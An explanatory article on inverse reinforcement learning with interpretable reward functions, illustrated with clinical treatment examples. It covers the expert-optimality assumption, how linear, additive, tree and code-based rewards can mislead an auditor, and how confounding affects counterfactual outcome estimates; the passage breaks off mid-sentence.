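# Inverse reinforcement learning with interpretable rewards, and what it assumes about the expert's optimality

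## Reading preferences from recorded behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a decision-maker seems to want from a record of what it did. They express these preferences as a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm finds behaviour that collects a high total score. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, according to a post on the forum LessWrong. Economists had already reached much the same problem separately. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey IRL alongside dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics that also infers preferences from choices over time, and find that the two fields have converged on similar mathematics.

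Many IRL methods represent the reward as a neural network or a random forest. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) criticises such "black-box" models for having many parameters and being hard to interpret. Researchers who want to explain behaviour therefore give up some flexibility and write the reward in readable terms, most simply as a weight on each expected outcome of an action. This lets someone other than the decision-maker audit the decisions. For example, a hospital could learn that its doctors weigh tumour shrinkage about twice as heavily as side effects, and ask whether they should.

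The doctors almost certainly did no such arithmetic, and some may have decided badly. Whether the fitted weights mean anything depends on how the doctors made their decisions and how good those decisions were.

The literature calls the decision-maker whose behaviour is recorded the *expert*, as Arora and Doshi (2018) do in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The expert can be a person, an institution or a trained model, and the word implies no merit. In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the experts are payment fraudsters.

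### The parts of a sequential decision

A doctor who sees cancer patients at regular visits decides each time whether to treat. These decisions are sequential because each one changes the situation in which the next is made. Treatment today shrinks the tumour, but it also leaves the patient less able to bear treatment next month.

What the doctor has to go on is the *history*, everything on record about the case up to the moment of decision, past actions included. If $x_t$ stands for the measurements at visit $t$ and $a_t$ for the action, the history is

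$$h_t = (x_0, a_0, x_1, a_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, x_t).$$

Much of the IRL literature uses a *state*, a snapshot assumed to contain everything relevant. In *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020) argue that this assumption rarely holds in medicine, because treatment usually depends on how a patient has changed over time. For example, a tumour that has shrunk to a given size is a different case from one that has grown to it.

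A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each history, written $\pi(a \mid h)$. If $\pi(\text{treat} \mid h) = 0.8$, the doctor would treat about eighty in a hundred patients with that history. The *reward function* $R(h,a)$ scores taking action $a$ after history $h$. In the readable version it is a weighted sum,

$$R(h,a) = w_u\,U(h,a) + w_z\,Z(h,a),$$

where $U$ and $Z$ are the tumour volume and the side effects to expect after that action. These are *what-if outcomes*: they exist for the action that the doctor took and equally for the one that the doctor passed over. The *reward weights* $w_u$ and $w_z$ are both negative for a doctor who wants less of each.

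Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much less: a reward $t$ visits ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. With $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward ten visits away keeps about 90% of its weight, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ it keeps about a thousandth. Adding everything up gives the *value* of following a policy from a given history onwards,

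$$V^{\pi}(h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(h_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, h_0 = h,\ \pi\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over everything that might happen. The *action-value*, or Q, is the same sum with the first action fixed in advance and the policy in charge afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(h,a) = R(h,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi}(h')\big],$$

where $h'$ is the history one visit later. An optimal policy always picks an action with the highest Q, on the understanding that later choices will be optimal too.

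### The problem run backwards

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the inverse problem as extracting a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior". They worked with states and considered evidence from either a complete policy or, more realistically, a finite set of recorded trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one case.

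The word "optimal" does most of the work. Suppose that there are finitely many states and that the reward depends only on the state. Then the immediate reward is the same whatever the expert does next, so it drops out of the comparison between actions. What remains is a claim about the future: in every state, the expert's action leads on to at least as much value as any alternative would. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of next-state probabilities when the expert chooses, and $P_a$ the same table when the action is always $a$. The values of all states under the expert's policy are $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$, with $I$ the identity matrix, and the condition is

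$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

entry by entry. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) present this as a set of linear constraints on the reward, which standard software can handle, and note the catch at once. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, because if nothing matters then every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell called the existence of many fitting rewards *degeneracy*, and proposed choosing among them by a heuristic: prefer a reward under which the observed policy stands out most clearly from the others.

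The optimality assumption is a *behavioural model*, a rule that turns a reward function into actions. IRL has to assume some such rule to infer the reward from the actions. Skalse and Abate (2023) make the same point about people in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, noting that inferring preferences from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related. They also note that IRL is related to revealed preference in economics, which mostly deals with single choices, whereas IRL deals with long sequences of them. Exact maximisation is the strictest rule in common use. The popular alternatives add noise, so that better actions are more likely but not certain.

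### Imitating an expert and explaining one

Ng and Russell wanted to use inverse reinforcement learning both for apprenticeship learning, in which a machine acquires a skill from demonstrations, and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples of such systems. In *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) also distinguish between learning a policy from an expert and learning the reward for its own sake.

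Behaviour cloning copies an expert's actions directly, without learning a reward. Arora and Doshi argue that a reward transfers better, because even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy unusable, while the reward still defines the goal. In one of their examples, researchers learned the preferences of a remote-controlled helicopter's operator over 24 features of flight, then used the resulting reward to train advanced manoeuvres. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. That function is too large for people to interpret by reading its parameters, but recommending routes doesn't require them to.

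An imitator uses the reward only as a step towards a policy, so the reward need not be correct. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, "even though we may never recover the expert's reward function". This guarantee is useful for building a helicopter controller, but much less useful to an auditor, who needs the reward itself rather than a controller.

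Someone who wants to explain behaviour needs the recovered reward to be right, at least in the respects the explanation relies on. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives the example of a health economist who studies physicians' treatment decisions to quantify the trade-off they implicitly make between risk and benefit. The records contain situations and actions but not the reward, so the economist cannot check the inferred reward against the true one. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023), economists and cognitive scientists tend to analyse the recovered reward, while machine-learning researchers more often treat IRL as a way to imitate the expert.

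A Danish example from Rawat and Rust shows why economists care about estimating preferences correctly. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data provide almost no direct evidence about the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate other rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. If the estimated preferences had matched behaviour under the old tax but been wrong about why people buy cars, the simulation's results could have been badly wrong.

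Bica and colleagues aim to explain the expert's behaviour. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise some reward "without necessarily succeeding", but they do not assume that doctors calculate what-if outcomes. The weights describe how the doctors are in effect behaving. This *as-if reading* avoids an implausible claim about what goes on in doctors' heads, but the auditor must still assume that the recorded choices are consistent with a single set of weights, which may not be true.

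### Two patients

This example uses invented numbers. Tumour volume and side effects each range from 0 (none) to 1 (worst), and for now only the next visit counts. The two pairs of weights come from a simulation by Bica and colleagues, the first for a doctor who treats aggressively and the second for a more cautious one.

| Patient and action | Tumour volume | Side effects | Score with weights (-0.7, -0.3) | Score with weights (-0.3, -0.7) |
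|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, treat | 0.40 | 0.50 | -0.43 | -0.47 |
| A, do not treat | 0.70 | 0.20 | -0.55 | -0.35 |
| B, treat | 0.40 | 0.30 | -0.37 | -0.33 |
| B, do not treat | 0.70 | 0.20 | -0.55 | -0.35 |

The first entry is $(-0.7 \times 0.40) + (-0.3 \times 0.50) = -0.43$, and the others are calculated the same way. Values closer to zero are better. The aggressive doctor treats both patients, and the cautious one treats only B.

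Now we observe the doctor's choices but not the weights. Treating patient A reduces tumour volume by 0.30 and adds 0.30 of side effects. If the doctor treats A and is maximising reward, then $0.30\,|w_u| \ge 0.30\,|w_z|$, so tumour volume counts at least as much as side effects. One decision gives only this inequality, which weights of (-0.7, -0.3), (-0.51, -0.49) and (-0.99, -0.01) all satisfy.

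Treating patient B gives the same 0.30 reduction in the tumour as treating A but adds only 0.10 of side effects, so it requires only that $|w_u|$ be at least a third of $|w_z|$. If a doctor treats B but not A, the ratio $|w_u|/|w_z|$ therefore lies between one third and one. The cautious weights, with a ratio of about 0.43, fall within this range. A third patient, for whom the same benefit came with 0.20 of side effects, would show whether the ratio is above or below two thirds. If the doctor is a strict maximiser, another hundred patients exactly like A would not narrow the range, because each would give the same constraint, so the variety of cases matters more here than their number. The decisions can constrain only the ratio, since doubling both weights changes none of them.

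The doctor could also treat A and decline to treat B. No pair of negative weights allows this, since the ratio would have to be both at least one and at most a third. The doctor may have made a mistake, B may have had failing kidneys that were never recorded, or the doctor may have expected different side effects from the ones in the table. We can tell from the arithmetic only that something in the account is wrong.

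Even consistent patterns are harder to interpret when the doctor looks beyond the next visit. Suppose that at the visit after that, patient A would be at (0.10, 0.20) with treatment now and at (0.90, 0.10) without it, and that nothing later matters. With the cautious weights, treating now scores $-0.47 - 0.17\gamma$, and not treating scores $-0.35 - 0.34\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the cautious doctor still leaves A alone (-0.52 against -0.555), but at $\gamma = 0.9$ the same doctor treats (-0.623 against -0.656). An auditor who considered only the next visit would see A receiving treatment, conclude that the ratio was at least one, and call a far-sighted but cautious doctor aggressive. Bica and colleagues take the discount factor as known, but in a real audit somebody has to choose it.

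### What an auditor has to settle

The inference takes a few lines when there are two patients and a table of outcomes. A real record includes the choices but lacks most of the outcomes, so an auditor has to make several decisions, roughly in this order.

1. Which outcomes belong in the reward? If the doctor also cares about cost or about the patient's wishes, and the reward has no term for them, the weights on tumour volume and side effects may shift to make up for it.
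2. What would have happened otherwise? The record shows what followed the treatment of patient A. The row for leaving A untreated has to come from an estimate, and the doctor's own habits in choosing whom to treat can bias that estimate.
3. How should the weights be fitted? Thousands of real decisions will rarely agree on a single bracket, so a method has to trade their inequalities off against one another, as the counterfactual IRL of Bica and colleagues does by comparing long-run totals of outcomes.
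4. How optimal is the expert? The auditor may assume exact maximisation, or Boltzmann-rational choice (a common model of noisy maximisation), or some particular kind of error. Apparent errors can also come from the record itself: Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that near-optimal decisions can look suboptimal when the data lack something that the decision-maker saw.
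5. What can the result bear? A ratio between one third and one might be enough to show that a hospital treats less aggressively than its neighbour, if the neighbour's ratio is clearly above one. It would be a poor basis for a complaint against one doctor over one patient.

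## Choosing the outcomes and the form of the reward

Before fitting a reward, an auditor must decide which outcomes to include and how to combine them. People can read a reward when each term has a name and unit used in the expert's profession, and when they can see what one term contributes without working through the others. More flexible forms can describe more kinds of preference, but their individual terms tend to be harder to read on their own.

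### Weights on outcomes, states and hidden units

The tumour example used the simplest form, a weighted sum of two what-if outcomes. For any number of outcomes, Bica and colleagues write it as

$$R(h,a) = w \cdot \mathbb{E}[Y(a) \mid h],$$

where $Y(a)$ lists the outcomes that would follow action $a$, and the dot stands for the weighted sum. A separate statistical model supplies the expectations. They applied this form to the records of 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. Temperature got the largest weight and white blood cell count the next largest, which fits medical guidelines, since both can signal a serious infection.

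Many earlier methods put the weights on features of the current state instead. If those features are named measurements, the weights are readable too, and over a long run of decisions the two forms are closer than they look. Let $r(s)$ be the score of a state. Crediting each action with the state that it leads to gives a total of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_{t+1}) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t) - r(s_0)\Big).$$

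The starting state $s_0$ is the same under every policy, so both versions rank policies in the same order, but the what-if form is easier to use at a single decision. Patient A's tumour has the same volume today whether or not the doctor treats, so a weight on today's volume adds the same amount to both actions, and the reader has to trace the consequences through later visits to see any preference between them. Some methods also include the action itself as a feature. A positive weight on "treat" then shows that the doctor tends to treat, but not why.

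The deep successor feature network of Lee and colleagues, one of the methods that Bica and colleagues compare with their own, takes its features from the hidden layers of a neural network. Its reward is still a weighted sum, but each weight applies to a quantity with no name or unit. Bica and colleagues could test how well the method matched the expert's treatments, but they had to leave it out of their comparison of recovered weights.

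### What a weight depends on

A list of weights looks easy to interpret: the bigger the number, the more the expert cares. But the size of a weight depends on the scale of its outcome. In the simulation by Bica and colleagues, tumour volume can reach 50 and side effects 15, and they rescale both to run from 0 to 1. Their cautious doctor has weights of -0.3 on tumour volume and -0.7 on side effects. Suppose that a second analyst has one patient on file with a tumour of 150, and therefore divides tumour volume $x$ by 150. The weight has to triple to leave the reward unchanged:

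$$-0.3 \times \frac{x}{50} = -0.9 \times \frac{x}{150}.$$

The weights are now -0.9 and -0.7. The analyst rescales them so that their sizes add up to 1 again, and reports -0.56 and -0.44. Tumour volume now has the larger weight, so the doctor appears aggressive instead of cautious, although the doctor's decisions are the same.

Rescaling does not change the exchange rate in natural units. One unit of side effects counts as much as 7.8 units of tumour volume on either scale, since $(0.7/15)/(0.3/50)$ and $(0.44/15)/(0.56/150)$ are equal apart from rounding. An auditor should therefore report exchange rates in the units on the patient's chart. This matters most when comparing hospitals. If each hospital's analyst standardises outcomes by the spread among that hospital's own patients, differences between the patient groups can make the weights differ.

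Correlated outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose two blood-pressure readings, on a common scale, always rise by the same amount as each other after treatment. Each action then gets the same reward whether the weights are 0.5 and 0, 0 and 0.5, or 1.5 and -1.0. The last pair seems to describe a doctor who wants one reading high and the other low. Data from more patients cannot distinguish the three pairs as long as the readings keep moving together. In real records they move together only approximately, so the data do favour some pair of weights, but noise can strongly affect which one.

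An omitted outcome can do more damage because the reader gets no hint that it is missing. Suppose a doctor has weights of -0.3 on tumour volume, -0.4 on side effects and -0.3 on days in hospital, and every treatment that adds 0.1 of side effects also adds 0.1 of hospital stay. If the analyst has no term for hospital stay, the fit adds its weight to that of side effects. The fitted reward is then (-0.3, -0.7), the same as the cautious doctor's, and it reproduces every decision in the record. Then the hospital opens a day clinic, and treatment no longer means a longer stay. For a patient whose treatment would bring 0.30 less tumour and 0.20 more side effects, the fitted weights still predict that the doctor will refuse to treat, because the smaller tumour adds 0.09 to the reward and the side effects subtract 0.14. The real doctor now treats, because the side effects subtract only 0.08.

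Asking experts what they care about helps, but they forget things. *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) points out that an intensive-care doctor might say a drug is for raising blood pressure, but not mention keeping the dose low to avoid drug-induced shock.

### A curve for each outcome

Even with the right outcomes on a sensible scale, a linear reward keeps rising however far an outcome moves in the favoured direction. If it favours lower temperature, it scores a patient at 34 degrees above one at 37.

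A straight line can also make experts who want the same thing look different. Suppose that doctors at two hospitals value each point of blood pressure gained below 65 at 1 and each point above it at nothing. If 80% of decisions at the first hospital and 20% at the second concern patients below 65, a line that averages over decisions will have a slope of roughly 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second. An auditor would conclude that doctors at the first hospital care four times as much about blood pressure.

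Generalised additive models avoid this by giving each outcome a curve of its own:

$$R = f_1(Y_1) + f_2(Y_2) + \dots + f_d(Y_d).$$

The linear reward is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. No curve depends on the value of another outcome, so a reader can look at one graph at a time, with the outcome on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the reward on the vertical axis. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) combined this form with what-if outcomes.

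They began with a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it let them write the true reward themselves. The simulated patients have four vital signs, each with a few coarse levels, and three treatments the doctor can switch on or off. An exactly optimal policy generated 5,000 trajectories. The true reward was linear in one version and curved in the other, where, for instance, a middle level of glucose scored best and both extremes scored worst. The table gives results for three forms of reward at a discount factor of 0.9. "Score" is the true reward the learned policy collected, and "distance" is the gap between the fitted graphs and the true ones.

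| Form of the fitted reward | Score, true reward curved | Distance | Score, true reward linear | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | -6.449 | 0.471 | 1.698 | 0.016 |
| Additive | -0.894 | 0.282 | 1.682 | 0.073 |
| Neural network | -0.947 | not readable | 1.687 | not readable |
| Expert, for comparison | -0.883 | 0 | 1.708 | 0 |

When the true reward was curved, the linear form failed badly and the additive form came close to the expert. The additive form's extra flexibility did little harm when the true reward was linear. These conditions favored the method because the expert was optimal, the model of each treatment's effects was perfect, and the curved reward was itself additive. Even so, choosing the correct form didn't guarantee the correct sign. With a linear true reward and a discount factor of 0.5, the linear form got the direction of the glucose effect wrong, and the additive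 form came closer (a distance of 0.195 against 0.343).

Chang and colleagues then studied real treatment of hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure) in 9,404 intensive-care stays from the public database MIMIC-III. They used up to 72 hours of each stay, split into two-hour windows. In each window the doctor chose one of four levels of intravenous fluid and one of four levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward covered 29 measurements that change over time.

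Several of the additive curves bend close to the thresholds clinical guidelines would set. The reward for mean arterial pressure increases once the pressure passes 65 and falls after 100. The reward for lactate, which builds up when tissue is short of oxygen, drops beyond 2. The reward for body temperature is highest between 36 and 38 degrees.

The authors describe the slope of the linear reward as contrary to clinical sense for ten of the 16 measurements they discuss. The reward favoured deeper coma, lower urine output, higher lactate, and lower systolic blood pressure in patients being treated for low blood pressure. Doctors don't want any of these, so the model must be wrong somewhere.

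Their explanation is that a linear model trying to fit nonlinear preferences compensates by reversing the signs of correlated outcomes. In an invented example, treatment can leave blood pressure at 0 (too low), 1 (on target) or 2 (above target). The doctor values the last two equally, so the true rewards are 0, 1 and 1. Urine output recovers only in the last case, so its values are 0, 0 and 1. Blood pressure minus urine output is then 0, 1 and 1, which matches the true rewards exactly. The linear reward has reproduced the threshold by subtracting urine output, and a reader would conclude that the doctor wants the patient to produce less urine.

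The additive curves also have faults. One gives a high reward to a systolic pressure of around 200, and another to low blood oxygen. The authors call both likely artefacts, and they don't think a heart rate of 20 should get a high reward either. The test also has a weakness. The authors took most of their normal ranges from health-information websites, and agreement with a normal range shows only that a curve is plausible. An audit is supposed to find out whether doctors depart from guidelines, but it can never find a departure if the auditor trusts the curves that match the guidelines and calls the rest artefacts.

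How well each policy predicts the doctors' actions does not settle which form of reward to choose here. Chang and colleagues report that the policy from the linear reward matched the doctors' actions 74.8% of the time and the policy from the additive reward 74.7%, while directly copying the doctors reached 72.0%. Yet the linear policy prescribed only fluids and ignored vasopressors, which the doctors did use. The match is high partly because the first half of training keeps the policy close to a copy of the doctors' behaviour. Without that constraint, the additive model's match falls to 12.9%. A good match can therefore come from the copying, so it is weak evidence about the reward.

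The additive policy also prescribed higher doses than the doctors did. The authors suggest that the outcomes predicted by their patient model may change only at higher doses. Another possible explanation is that the reward omits a relevant outcome. It has no term for dose, so it discourages large doses only when the predicted measurements show the harm.

With a curved reward, unlike a linear one, scoring the average outcome can give a different result from averaging the scores of the possible outcomes. Suppose a treatment leaves half of its patients at a pressure of 45 and half at 85. The average is 65, which is on target, but half of the patients are in danger. Chang and colleagues apply their curves to the predicted next measurement, so an auditor can't tell from the curves whether the doctors were avoiding that kind of risk.

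The reward also leaves out anything that treatment can't change, such as age, sex and ethnicity. In an additive reward, these would add the same amount to every action and so wouldn't affect the choice. To find out whether doctors weigh outcomes differently for women and men, an auditor has to fit a separate reward for each group or let the curves vary between them.

### Rewards for combinations of outcomes

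Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used a tree-structured reward, which, unlike an additive one, can represent low blood pressure as tolerable on its own but alarming together with low urine output. The intensive-care doctors they interviewed tended to think of measurements in discrete terms, as acceptable or concerning. The model therefore splits each measurement into low, medium and high, learns the boundaries between them, and gives every combination its own reward.

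The number of combinations triples with each added measurement. Five measurements (mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate) give $3^5 = 243$ combinations, and the 29 measurements of Chang and colleagues would give about 69 trillion. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez chose their five in consultation with clinicians and added a penalty that pushes unimportant rewards towards zero. About 73 of the 243 combinations kept a non-negligible reward.

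They fitted the model to 16,502 patients from MIMIC-III, with 25 possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. Its policy matched the doctors' action 64.43% of the time, compared with 71.08% for an unrestricted neural reward and 73.69% for a policy that imitated the doctors directly. Some of this gap may come from the restriction to five measurements, and some from the coarse ranges. These figures are not comparable with those of Chang and colleagues, because the doctors in that study chose from 16 combinations over longer windows.

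The paper also tried to summarise the learned neural reward by fitting an ordinary decision tree with 243 leaves to it. The typical error was 0.8 on rewards scaled from -1 to 1, so the tree captured very little. Someone who wants a readable reward may have to restrict its form from the start.

A practising intensive-care doctor then examined the tree-structured reward. He agreed with the general trends and with the cut-off for low urine output. The lower boundary for blood pressure, around 47, was below what he had expected, but he thought it could make sense as a situation to avoid, because a doctor might act at 55 so that the pressure never falls to 47. He objected to some of the middle rewards, which penalised creatinine more than blood pressure although the two treatments can do little about creatinine. The most extreme rewards were similar each time the model was run, while the order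 of the middle ones varied. The doctor's doubts therefore concerned the part of the reward that was also unstable, which is useful to know in an audit. However, this was one doctor's opinion, and he knew what the treatments were for.

### Rewards written as code

In 2023, researchers were using large language models to write reward programs, but their methods needed a description of the task or access to the true reward. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) instead use demonstrations to produce a reward written as a Python program. A language model drafts several programs from expert and random trajectories, and each program scores a situation. The method keeps the programs that best separate expert situations from the rest, gives the language model examples they scored incorrectly, has it revise the programs, and repeats.

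The evidence comes from games, simulated robots and a phone interface. In BabyAI, a set of small maze tasks, the method worked from eight expert trajectories per task. Agents trained on the resulting programs usually did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. When a single reward had to cover many tasks, they succeeded 92% of the time, against 95% with the true reward. A standard imitation method that learns a neural reward reached 31% with 2,000 trajectories per task. On one new task, opening a matching door, agents trained on the programs reached 35%, against 79% with the true reward. The method also performed poorly on a simulated humanoid, and the authors name situations with very many variables as its main limitation.

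This is good evidence that a language model can recover a goal from a few demonstrations, but an auditor can't learn much from it about trade-offs. The BabyAI expert was a program that solves the mazes optimally. Only the last situation of each demonstration counted as a positive example, so the learned code had to recognise success. A doctor's reward has to specify how much benefit justifies a given amount of harm, and the doctor may be far from optimal.

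A reward written as code can also mislead readers. When a correct reward trained an agent poorly, Sapora and colleagues had the language model add terms that rise steadily along the expert's path, so that the learner got earlier feedback. These terms are there to help training, but someone who reads them as preferences would conclude that the expert values each intermediate step for its own sake. An auditor could ask for the version without these terms, but that reward may not reproduce the behaviour.

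Language models can also help choose the outcomes. *Masked IRL* (2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction in plain language. A language model marks which parts of the situation are irrelevant to the instruction, and training then penalises a reward that responds to those parts. This should reduce accidental weights on things that happened to vary. In an audit, however, the masking could remove an outcome the expert cared about but never mentioned, which would bring back the hospital-stay problem.

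### Whether people can use what they read

To predict what an expert will do from a short list of weights, a reader also needs to know what each action would lead to and how far ahead the expert looks. With the same weights, the cautious doctor treated patient A at a discount factor of 0.9 but not at 0.5.

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez had a doctor comment on their reward, but they didn't measure whether he could predict decisions better after seeing it. Bica and colleagues compared their rewards with medical knowledge, as did Chang and colleagues, but neither group tested the rewards with readers. Sapora and colleagues argue that their rewards are readable because they are written as code, and they measured how often their programs reused the same functions.

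The most closely related experiments used trained game-playing agents, whose rewards the experimenters already knew. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* put 124 non-experts into four groups and tested how well they understood an agent in a simple strategy game. One group saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected in future, one saw maps of its attention, one saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the combination improved understanding by a statistically significant amount over the control. With about thirty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the bars alone, but it does not support the idea that reward information is enough by itself.

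*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) tested participants on a question closer to one an auditor would ask. Participants, most of whom rated their knowledge of AI as low, watched an agent in four scenarios with explanations, then said which of two parts of the reward the agent preferred. Some explanations broke the reward into its parts, some showed what a different action would have led to, and some did both. The same design would suit a hospital audit. Doctors could see a colleague's past cases with or without the fitted reward, then predict what the colleague did in new ones. If the reward didn't improve their predictions, its readable form would have little practical value.

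Such a test should use decisions from before anyone saw the reward, because explanations can change behaviour. In the user study of *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), some participants learned which feature of a task the robot had failed to understand, and then demonstrated the task again. Their demonstrations became less constrained on the other features and also varied more on the feature in question. In one task, the standard deviation on that feature was 0.099, compared with 0.022 for people given no guidance. Doctors who have just read that they neglect side effects may overcorrect in the same way, and a reward fitted to their next hundred decisions would partly describe their reaction to the audit.

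## Estimating what other actions would have led to

The reward weights depend on the difference between what followed the doctor's action and what would have followed the alternatives. The analyst has to estimate the outcomes of the alternatives, and errors in those estimates lead to wrong conclusions about what the doctor wants.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians call the result that would follow an action its *potential outcome*. Let $Y_{t+1}[a]$ be the measurements at the next visit if the doctor takes action $a$ now. Every patient has one potential outcome for each action, but the record shows only the one for the action the doctor took.

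A what-if outcome is the average of a potential outcome over patients with the same history, $\mathbb{E}[Y_{t+1}[a] \mid h_t]$. It uses only the history up to the decision, so it is a forecast, and it is the same for every patient with that history. Bica and colleagues call this a counterfactual, but that word often refers to how one past case would have gone under a different action, given what actually happened. For example, we might use a patient's unusually good response to treatment to work out how she would have done without it.

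Estimating it from records takes three standard assumptions:

- *Consistency*: the outcome on record after an action is the potential outcome for that action. This fails if "treat" covers two different doses, or if treating one patient affects another.
- *No hidden confounders*: once we know the history, the doctor's choice tells us nothing more about the potential outcomes. This fails if the doctor noticed that a patient looked frail, withheld treatment for that reason, and never wrote it down.
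- *Overlap*: after every history that occurs, every action has some chance of being chosen.

Together they give

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{t+1}[a] \mid h_t] = \mathbb{E}[Y_{t+1}[a] \mid h_t, a_t = a] = \mathbb{E}[x_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t = a].$$

The first equality holds because, without hidden confounders, the patients who received action $a$ are representative of all patients with that history. The second follows from consistency, and overlap ensures that some patients with that history received $a$. The last expression contains only recorded quantities, so an ordinary regression can estimate it.

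### How a helpful treatment can look harmful

In this invented example, a doctor treats 80 of 100 patients with severe disease and 20 of 100 patients with mild disease.

| Patients | Number treated | Later tumour volume | Number untreated | Later tumour volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 0.6 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Mild | 20 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.4 |
| All | 100 | 0.52 | 100 | 0.48 |

Treatment reduces tumour volume by 0.2 in both groups, but the treated patients end up with larger tumours on average because most of them were severely ill to begin with. Severity is a *confounder* because it affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

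If the analyst leaves severity out, treatment appears to increase tumour volume by 0.04. Each of the 100 decisions to treat then counts as evidence that the doctor wants larger tumours, whereas including severity makes the same decisions evidence that the doctor wants smaller ones.

The corrected numbers still don't explain why the doctor treats severe patients four times as often. With a linear reward, a reduction of 0.2 is worth the same in both groups, so treatment is equally justified in both unless the side effects differ. A curved reward could explain the pattern if a drop from 0.8 to 0.6 is worth more than a drop from 0.4 to 0.2.

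### Confounding that builds up over time

Including severity in the regression solves the problem for a single decision. But for a sequence of decisions, adjusting for the history at the start is generally not enough, as Frauen, Hess and Feuerriegel (2024) explain in *Model-agnostic meta-learners for estimating heterogeneous treatment effects over time*.

Suppose 200 patients with identical histories all receive treatment at a first visit. By the second visit, half are severe and half are mild, and the doctor's treatment decisions and their results are those in the table. The patients treated at both visits have an average tumour volume of 0.52. If the doctor had treated everyone at both visits, the average would have been 0.40. Adjusting for the history at the first visit can't remove this difference, because all 200 patients had the same history.

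Comparing only patients with the same severity at the second visit causes a different error. Suppose that 90% of the patients would have become severe without the first treatment. Treating everyone only at the second visit would then give $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.56$, so adding the first treatment has a benefit of 0.16, all from preventing severe disease. A regression that holds later severity fixed omits this benefit from its estimate, which is why *Addressing missing data in the estimation of time‐varying treatments* rejects standard regression adjustment for this kind of problem.

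*G-computation* finds the right answer by working backwards. It first predicts the final tumour volume from severity and treatment at the second visit, which gives 0.6 and 0.2 for treated patients at the two severity levels. It then averages those predictions over the severities that the first treatment leads to. Half the patients end up at each level, so the average is 0.40.

### Weighting and balancing

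Bica and colleagues name two other remedies. *Inverse probability weighting* weights each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment that the patient received. In the table, a treated severe patient had an 80% chance of treatment and counts as $1/0.8 = 1.25$ patients, while a treated mild patient had a 20% chance and counts as 5. The 80 treated severe patients and the 20 treated mild patients therefore each count as 100. The weighted averages are 0.40 with treatment and 0.60 without, which restores the difference of 0.2.

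The weights multiply over several visits. A patient whose treatment had a 20% chance at each of five visits counts as $5^5 = 3{,}125$ patients, and can dominate the estimate. Analysts sometimes cap the weights, but Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time*, object that this adds a bias nobody can control, since choosing the right cap would require the missing outcomes. Their method gives more weight to histories after which both treatment plans being compared were reasonably likely. For a single decision, a history after which the doctor treats half the time gets a weight of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and one after which the doctor treats 99% of the time gets about 0.01. This makes the estimates more stable, but it doesn't much help an auditor who wants to know about the patients the doctor nearly always treats.

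The other remedy is a *balanced representation*, a summary of the history that gives no clue to which treatment the patient received. Bica, Jordon and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Counterfactual Treatment Outcomes over Time Through Adversarially Balanced Representations*, produce one with the Counterfactual Recurrent Network (CRN), the model that Bica and colleagues use for their what-if outcomes. A neural network reads the history visit by visit and compresses it into a list of numbers. One branch predicts the next outcome from those numbers and the treatment, while another tries to guess the treatment from the numbers alone. Training adjusts the summary to lower

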